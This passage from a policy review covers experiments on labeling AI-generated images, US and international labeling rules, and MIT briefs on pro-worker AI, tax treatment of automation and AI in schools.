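The first experiment had 3,223 participants and compared four labels. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers varied), "Manipulated" by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" may be due to chance. These effects are modest, since a drop of 0.14 would put the average viewer at about the 44th percentile of belief among people who saw no label.

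In the second experiment, with 4,356 participants, the researchers built labels from separate pieces of information. Stating that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and stating that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.14, so the harm-based wording no longer had an advantage. A label with both statements lowered belief by 0.34, the largest effect in either experiment, but neither statement increased the other's effect.

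The results for sharing were different. The plain "AI-Generated" label had almost no effect on people's stated willingness to share (0.04 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero). The other three labels in the first experiment reduced it. So the choice between the two kinds of label may affect what people share more than what they believe, though the evidence comes mainly from one experiment.

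All the images were both AI-made and misleading, which is just one of the four cells in the brief's table. The experiments therefore can't show what happens to true claims, or to misleading photos that owe nothing to AI. In addition, participants reported what they would do instead of actually doing it, and some said they had missed the banner at first. (Wittenberg went to work for Meta after the research was finished.)

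Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested a wider range of posts. They showed 24 posts each to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts made true or false claims, illustrated with AI-made or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-made image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI-made images. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the groups that saw labels also believed true claims with AI-made images less and false claims with human-made images more. They seem to have judged claims by whether the image had a label, treating labeled ones as false and unlabeled ones as true.

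The groups that saw labels scored 0.41 on a standard measure of telling true claims from false ones, where 0 means guessing, and the group that saw none scored 0.47. The difference is barely statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels brought no overall benefit than that they did harm.

The researchers could not find enough true posts with realistic AI-made images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. This suggests that lost belief in true claims is a smaller problem today than in the experiment. Photos with misleading captions, however, are common.

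Other studies found conflicting results on whether labels make people doubt the content itself. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on political news images reduced both belief and willingness to share, even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* reports two other experiments on political images, in which labels changed people's views of how an image was made but not of whether it was accurate.

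The findings for text are also inconsistent. Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use lowered the credibility of correct science posts. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases the finding in its title on a survey of 1,601 Americans.

### Do unlabeled fakes become more believable?

Earlier research on fact-checking had found an "implied truth effect," in which putting warnings on some false headlines makes people find the headlines without warnings more credible, including the false ones. Wittenberg and colleagues conjectured in the 2023 brief that AI labels might have a similar "implied authenticity effect," in which labeling some fakes leads viewers to assume that everything else is real.

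In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw six AI-made images and six genuine news photos and said whether the events shown had happened. For two of the three groups, three randomly chosen AI-made images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading."

Both labels made an image seem less authentic, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, so here too the kind of label made no clear difference. Images without a label seemed slightly more authentic to people who had seen labels elsewhere, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the labels' own effect. The brief's authors had feared this effect, but it was clear only for genuine photos, where more trust is a good thing. For unlabeled fakes it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The study was too small to establish whether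 the effect differed between genuine photos and fakes.

If the full increase did apply to unlabeled fakes, a platform would need to label about one fake in six before its labels lowered belief in fakes overall. The figure is rough because people who see fewer labels may also infer less from a missing one. Still, a platform that relied on honest users to disclose their fakes could easily fall short of it.

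The two larger projects on political images reached different results. The experiments with 11,044 people found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect, apparently because labels made later unlabeled fakes seem more genuine but also made people more suspicious in general, and the two reactions canceled out. The effect probably exists but is small and may not appear everywhere.

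### The case against mandatory labels

Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue against compulsory labels in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They say that people who want to deceive can remove a watermark or use an open-source model that never adds one, and that content also arrives from countries with no labeling rules. They add that a label does not address the underlying harm. A fake nude still humiliates its subject when everyone knows it is fake, and a copied artwork infringes copyright whether a person or an AI made the copy. Readers may also reject an accurate report because it is labeled "AI-generated" and trust a bad one written by a human.

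They would rather encourage voluntary C2PA records on all kinds of content, teach people to judge what they see online, and pass laws against particular abuses, such as fake sexual images. They prefer to mark trustworthy content because they think little harm follows if a genuine photo loses its record, whereas viewers may be deceived if someone strips the label from a harmful fake.

The MIT brief already contains much of this. It also says that plenty of AI-made content is harmless and that people make plenty of harmful content without AI. An impact-based label would cover misleading material of either origin. Another possible reply is that signed records are so patchy because adoption is voluntary. But a mandate would hardly reach someone running an open-source model at home, and the brief has no good answer to that problem.

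But losing a genuine photo's record may be more harmful than Lisinska and Castro suppose. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photo or a matching AI image. Many people thought even the real photo was fake. Believing that the image was AI-made reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter, and its perceived quality, by about 10 percentage points, even when the photo was real. If viewers learn to expect a record on genuine photos, photographers whose records are lost during upload could face more of this suspicion.

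### Bills, rules and the NIST report

The brief cites the AI Labeling Act of 2023, the most obvious federal proposal, so the bill cannot be credited to the brief. The bipartisan bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required developers of generative AI to include "clear and conspicuous" disclosures in their systems' output. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a separate bill that year that would have had the FTC set and enforce watermark standards, but it never left committee. Seven leading technology companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-made.

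President Biden's executive order also predates the brief, so the brief did not shape its labeling provisions. The order directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on labeling and to report on methods for authenticating, labeling and detecting AI-made content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the department, released a draft of that report in April 2024 and the final version in November. The brief could have had some influence on the report.

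NIST concluded that no single technique is a complete solution, and it recommended layers of protection for sensitive uses such as election security. It also warned that authentic content can mislead, as the brief does with its example of recut footage. However, the report's chapter on harms does not cite the brief, and there is no firm evidence that NIST used the brief in the short part on showing provenance information to the public, where it would have been most useful. NIST had plenty of other advice, including responses to a public request for information.

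In a September 2024 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying AI tools for general use to require vendors to provide watermarks, signed records or something similar. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025, after revoking Biden's executive order on AI.

California has gone further with its AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, which applies to providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark giving the provider's name, the system's version and the time of creation in every image, video and audio clip their systems generate. They must also offer a free tool for checking whether their system made something. The user who makes the content decides whether to add a visible label.

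A 2025 amendment delayed the act's effective date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also bars large platforms, from January 2027, from knowingly removing standard provenance records that they can feasibly keep, and from 2028 it requires makers of new cameras and phones to offer such records. These rules directly address the weakness of C2PA and are close to the mandates that Wittenberg and colleagues had in mind. But C2PA's members were promoting signed records before the brief appeared, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the brief influenced the rules.

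California's hidden marks may also avoid some of the damage to true content, because most viewers will never see them. For the same reason, they will protect only people who check for them or use a platform that does. The EU and China have chosen more visible labels. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires them particularly for deepfakes, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, and China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on all AI-generated content since September 2025.

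## The briefs on pro-worker AI and on AI in schools

In *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) ask how to get companies to build AI that extends what workers can do instead of replacing them. The brief is older than the series it appeared in. They finished revising it on September 19, a week before Huttenlocher and colleagues circulated the first draft of the framework. All three are economists at MIT, and Acemoglu and Johnson later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson.

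### How AI could raise or lower wages

The argument starts from the tasks that make up a job. When a company automates a task, the people who specialized in it lose work or pay. Many then look for other jobs, often worse-paid ones, and the extra competition lowers pay there too. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore reject the hope that AI will reduce inequality by replacing accountants and financial analysts, because those workers would end up competing with people who earn less.

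Automation also makes things cheaper, and if it cuts costs a lot, people can spend more on other things, which creates jobs. But some automation saves a company money without doing the job well, like the phone menus airline customers must get through to reach a person. This kind of automation takes tasks from workers and creates little new demand to make up for it. Even very productive automation tends to shift national income from workers to the owners of the machines.

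New tasks push wages the other way. Machines drove more than half of the US labor force out of farming, but between about 1870 and 1970 factories and offices created plenty of better-paid work. Since then, automation has continued at the same pace while new tasks have appeared more slowly, especially for people without a four-year degree. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) drew on his own research to estimate that automation accounts for more than half, and perhaps three quarters, of the rise in US wage inequality since 1980.

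Workers can also gain from better tools for the tasks they already have. The brief cites three early studies of generative AI. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task about 56% faster. ChatGPT helped white-collar workers write faster and better, and the weakest writers improved most. Customer service agents became about 14% more productive, and new agents took three months to reach a level that had previously taken ten. But these studies measured output rather than pay. An office that can write twice as much may employ fewer writers if its customers want no more text than before.

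### A narrower definition in 2026

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) dealt with this problem in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* by sorting technologies into five types. Most real products mix several types.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at existing tasks | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | May rise or fall | Unclear |
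| Improves an existing machine | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automates a task | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor that lets a technician read blood oxygen without a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks, which need skilled installers | Rises | Yes |

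The authors changed their position most on the fourth type, which they call "expertise-leveling." In 2023 they hoped AI would "boost pay by leveling workers up," and they pointed to the gains among weak writers and new customer service agents. By 2026 they were warning that such tools also bring experienced workers more competition. They no longer call this kind of AI clearly good for workers, although the most encouraging evidence in their first brief came from it.

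They illustrate the difference with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who need federal certification and earn a median of $79,000. The first shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines would stop paying for mechanics' training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, which benefits most of them but lets beginners compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft. Only the third has no obvious losers, because hardly anyone does that work yet, and the authors admit that such cases may be rare.

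### Teachers, nurses and electricians

A teacher has to pick one pace for the whole class. The 2023 brief suggests that AI tutors could help pupils who fall behind, leaving the teacher more time for instruction and richer lessons. Its example is Khanmigo, a tutor built on GPT-4 that gives hints without revealing the answer. But Acemoglu and colleagues feared that school districts short of money would use the same technology to employ fewer teachers. They have since begun developing their own tool with several small companies and nonprofits. It would analyze pupils' quiz answers and suggest how to group them, though the teacher could ignore its suggestions. They plan to test it first in India.

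In health care, nurse practitioners already do work that only doctors used to do. The authors thought that with AI support, nurses and technicians could diagnose routine problems and recommend treatment, but the law often prevents this. The 2026 paper therefore adds looser licensing rules to the authors' proposals, and it notes that the American Medical Association has opposed giving nurse practitioners more authority for decades. Because this change is also expertise-leveling, some doctors might be worse off.

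The electrician in the brief meets a rare fault that she could fix if she knew what it was. By 2026, Schneider Electric, which makes and services electrical equipment, had an AI assistant that compared a technician's photos and notes with a large record of past problems. Engineers who use it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but they have no data on wages.

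### Why companies might choose the wrong kind

A manager can easily show that a machine saves money, while training people looks slow and uncertain. Machines also don't complain about pay or join unions. Acemoglu and colleagues blame AI developers' ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work), which directs effort toward imitating workers rather than helping them.

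None of this proves that the market is failing, since a company that neglected profitable tools would eventually lose to one that used them. The 2026 paper has a better argument. Suppose a few workers know how to make a hit product and therefore earn more than they could elsewhere. If managers use a machine to make these workers replaceable, the extra pay can go to shareholders instead. Profits may then rise even if the machine is worse at the job and the company's productivity falls. The paper cites research in which Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that firms do target such well-paid tasks for automation.

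The authors say there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to automation and how much to pro-worker tools, and they call their own view an informal assessment.

### The tax on a worker and the tax on a machine

The brief's first proposal is to tax labor and equipment equally. The brief gives no rates but relies on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimated that taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of what employers pay for labor. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the drop came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Acemoglu told the Senate that the rates were 25–30% for labor and about 5% for equipment.

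Suppose a worker would do a job for $60,000 a year in take-home pay, and a machine could do it for $60,000 before tax, with $45,000 covering wear and tear and $15,000 going to its owner as the required return. If the worker's pay is taxed at 25%, the employer must pay $80,000 for the worker to keep $60,000. At 30%, it must pay about $85,700. The 5% tax on the machine applies only to the owner's return, so it adds about $800. The company therefore saves $19,000 to $25,000 a year by choosing the machine, even though the machine is no better at the job and no cheaper before tax.

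Equal tax rates would narrow this gap but not close it. If both rates were 25%, the machine would cost $65,000 and the worker would still cost $80,000, because the tax on labor applies to the whole wage, while the tax on capital applies only to the return on the investment.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo would go beyond equal rates. In their model, the best rates are about 18% for labor and 27% for capital, and adopting them would raise employment by 4%. Welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption. An earlier draft, summarized in Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), put the best rates at 9% and 22% and the rise in employment at 6.5%. These figures changed enough between the draft and the published paper that they are only a rough guide, though in both versions the best rate is lower for labor than for capital.

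Two think tanks dispute the analysis. ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), a reply to an earlier MIT report on the same subject, contends that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues, using the example of self-checkout machines, that the economists leave out the useful things cashiers can do when they no longer have to run the checkout.

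The economists answer the second point by arguing that it matters which machines a tax would stop. If a self-checkout machine is barely cheaper than a cashier, society loses little by doing without it, and gains if the cashier would otherwise be out of work. As for wage growth, Acemoglu told the Senate that Congress could also even out the rates by cutting payroll taxes, without raising taxes on machinery. But payroll taxes pay for Social Security and much of Medicare, so Congress would have to find that money elsewhere.

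### The other proposals

The 2023 brief's second proposal is that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, limit surveillance of workers. The brief also proposes restricting poorly tested AI in hiring, firing and monitoring, and giving workers some say in how AI develops. The 2026 paper describes a call center company in Colombia that used cameras in employees' homes. Its software marked people as idle if they stopped typing and sent managers screenshots of anyone eating at their desk. Acemoglu and colleagues object partly on economic grounds, arguing that a company that can enforce obedience has less reason to motivate its staff by sharing profits.

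Third, the government would pay for research on AI that assists people. The model is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose competitions helped start the development of self-driving cars. In 2026 the authors singled out the question of why some pairings of a person and an AI system do better than either alone while others do worse. Such research could answer that question, and designers need the answer.

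Together, the fourth and fifth proposals call for a federal center of AI expertise to help agencies and regulators. Its specialists, who could not work for technology companies, would also advise public schools and health programs on whether a supposedly pro-worker product was good enough to adopt. This advice could be influential because the government is such a large customer. According to the 2026 paper, public insurance programs pay for 43% of US health spending, and taxpayers fund 92% of spending on schools.

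The later paper expands the list to nine proposals. Besides looser licensing, it adds stronger antitrust enforcement, so that start-ups don't have to build only what the largest AI companies want to buy, and legal protection against "expertise theft." Companies increasingly train AI on recordings of their employees' work. Few people would willingly train an apprentice who was going to replace them, and the paper calls for workers to have some ownership of the skills that a model copies.

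### Can a government tell the difference?

In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the definition contradicts itself. Expertise pays well because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability also makes it less valuable. For example, teaching everyone to read ended the advantage of the few who could, but nobody thinks schools are bad for workers. Gans adds that the effects of a technology are hard to predict, and that economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) took up his critique and added that millions of business decisions, rather than a plan made in Washington, determine how technology affects jobs.

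Gans is right that prediction is difficult, and the 2026 paper contains a good example. A start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest built an assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results with a camera. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two products are technically much alike and differ mainly in what their owners intend. They admit that they can't say whether employers will end up using the custodians' assistant the way Amazon uses its app. If an official certified the assistant based on its current use, the next employer could still use it differently.

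The reply on steering in general is stronger. Acemoglu told senators in 2023 that nobody has found a better source of innovation than the market, but that profit does not always lead innovation in a useful direction, and that the US government had led the way on antibiotics, computers and the internet. The 2026 paper adds the example of electronic health records. About 10% of US hospitals had them in 2009, when Congress passed a law with payments and penalties to encourage their use, and nearly all had them within a decade. At a launch event described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Autor spoke only of steering AI "modestly," and Acemoglu said that government could not do it alone.

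These examples show that governments can speed up a technology, but it is harder to know whom the technology will help. The safest proposals are therefore the ones that don't depend on knowing this. Tax rates that treat all equipment alike, limits on surveillance and looser licensing would work without anyone sorting products into good and bad. Certification and research grants require that judgment, as would the special tax on automation that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo suggest as a fallback if Congress won't fix the ordinary rates.

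### What has happened to work since

Some newer evidence supports the hopeful side of the brief. The 2026 paper describes a Chinese delivery platform where drivers with impaired hearing got worse reviews, largely because they had to phone customers to get into buildings. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that turned their typing into speech and the customers' replies into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these drivers, who tended to have more experience, then outperformed the others. But US employment of translators has declined modestly as machine translation has improved.

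Acemoglu and colleagues also argued that AI suits collaboration better than automation, because a tool must be almost flawless to replace an expert but not to advise one. This argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes, and they themselves expect the division of work between people and AI to shift as the technology matures.

According to the brief on pro-worker AI, labor's share of US national income fell from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016, and its share of the value added in manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%. The brief connects both declines with automation, but these figures predate generative AI, so they can't show how it has affected pay.

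### The Senate hearing and after

The pro-worker brief's use in Washington is better documented than that of the other briefs. In early November 2023 Acemoglu spoke at the Senate's private forum on AI and the workforce. In *Written Comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum* (Acemoglu, 2023), he called for policies to redirect AI toward workers. On November 8 he testified before the Senate homeland security committee, and his written statement cites the brief in a footnote. The statement repeats the brief's proposals on taxes, research and workplace surveillance, and suggests a "National Institutes of Computing" to coordinate the research. It also proposes a tax on digital advertising and property rights for people in their own data, neither of which is in the brief.

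*Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023) includes a transcript of an exchange between Acemoglu and Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican. Johnson said he did not know whether "this dysfunctional place" would find the right answers. He thought AI would mostly threaten graduates, while employers in his state could not find enough tradespeople. Acemoglu agreed that the country had undervalued skilled trades and said AI could help train more people for them. But he doubted that graduates would bear most of the loss, because those who lost their jobs would compete for lower-paid ones, an argument also made in the brief.

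A Senate record cites the brief, which is good evidence that it reached Congress, but one of its authors put the citation there. No tax or research bill is known to cite it.

The Labor Department's guidance matches the brief less closely. Biden's executive order required the department to write principles for employers, which it published in 2024. They included using AI to assist workers and improve their jobs, consulting workers about new systems, and handling their data responsibly. Unions and many others had asked for similar things, so the overlap does not show that the department used the brief. The principles were voluntary, and President Trump revoked the order behind them in January 2025.

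Congress has gone the opposite way on taxes. The right to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once had been shrinking since 2023, so the 5% rate Acemoglu gave the Senate was probably already too low. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full deduction, which again favors the machine in the $60,000 example.

### The schools brief and the bans of 2026

MIT's brief on schools came out too late for the December 2023 release. DiPaola and colleagues dated it July 19, 2024. DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues, in *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI in K-12*, hold that AI could significantly improve education if schools use it safely and fairly. They want the federal government to help in five areas:

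- research on AI in schools
- technical standards and audits
- help with buying products
- guidance for educators
- AI literacy, meaning an understanding of how AI works and how to use it

States and districts would still decide how to use AI. President Trump took up the last item in an April 2025 order to promote AI education, but there is no sign that the order drew on the brief.

In 2026 New York City and Los Angeles announced bans on student use of AI. DiPaola and colleagues left room for local choices, so the bans are consistent with their view of who should decide. But the bans make their hopes for the classroom harder to realize, although teachers can explain how AI works without having students use it.

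Bans may also hinder the research that DiPaola and colleagues wanted the federal government to support, because researchers cannot study classroom use of AI in a district that keeps it from all students.
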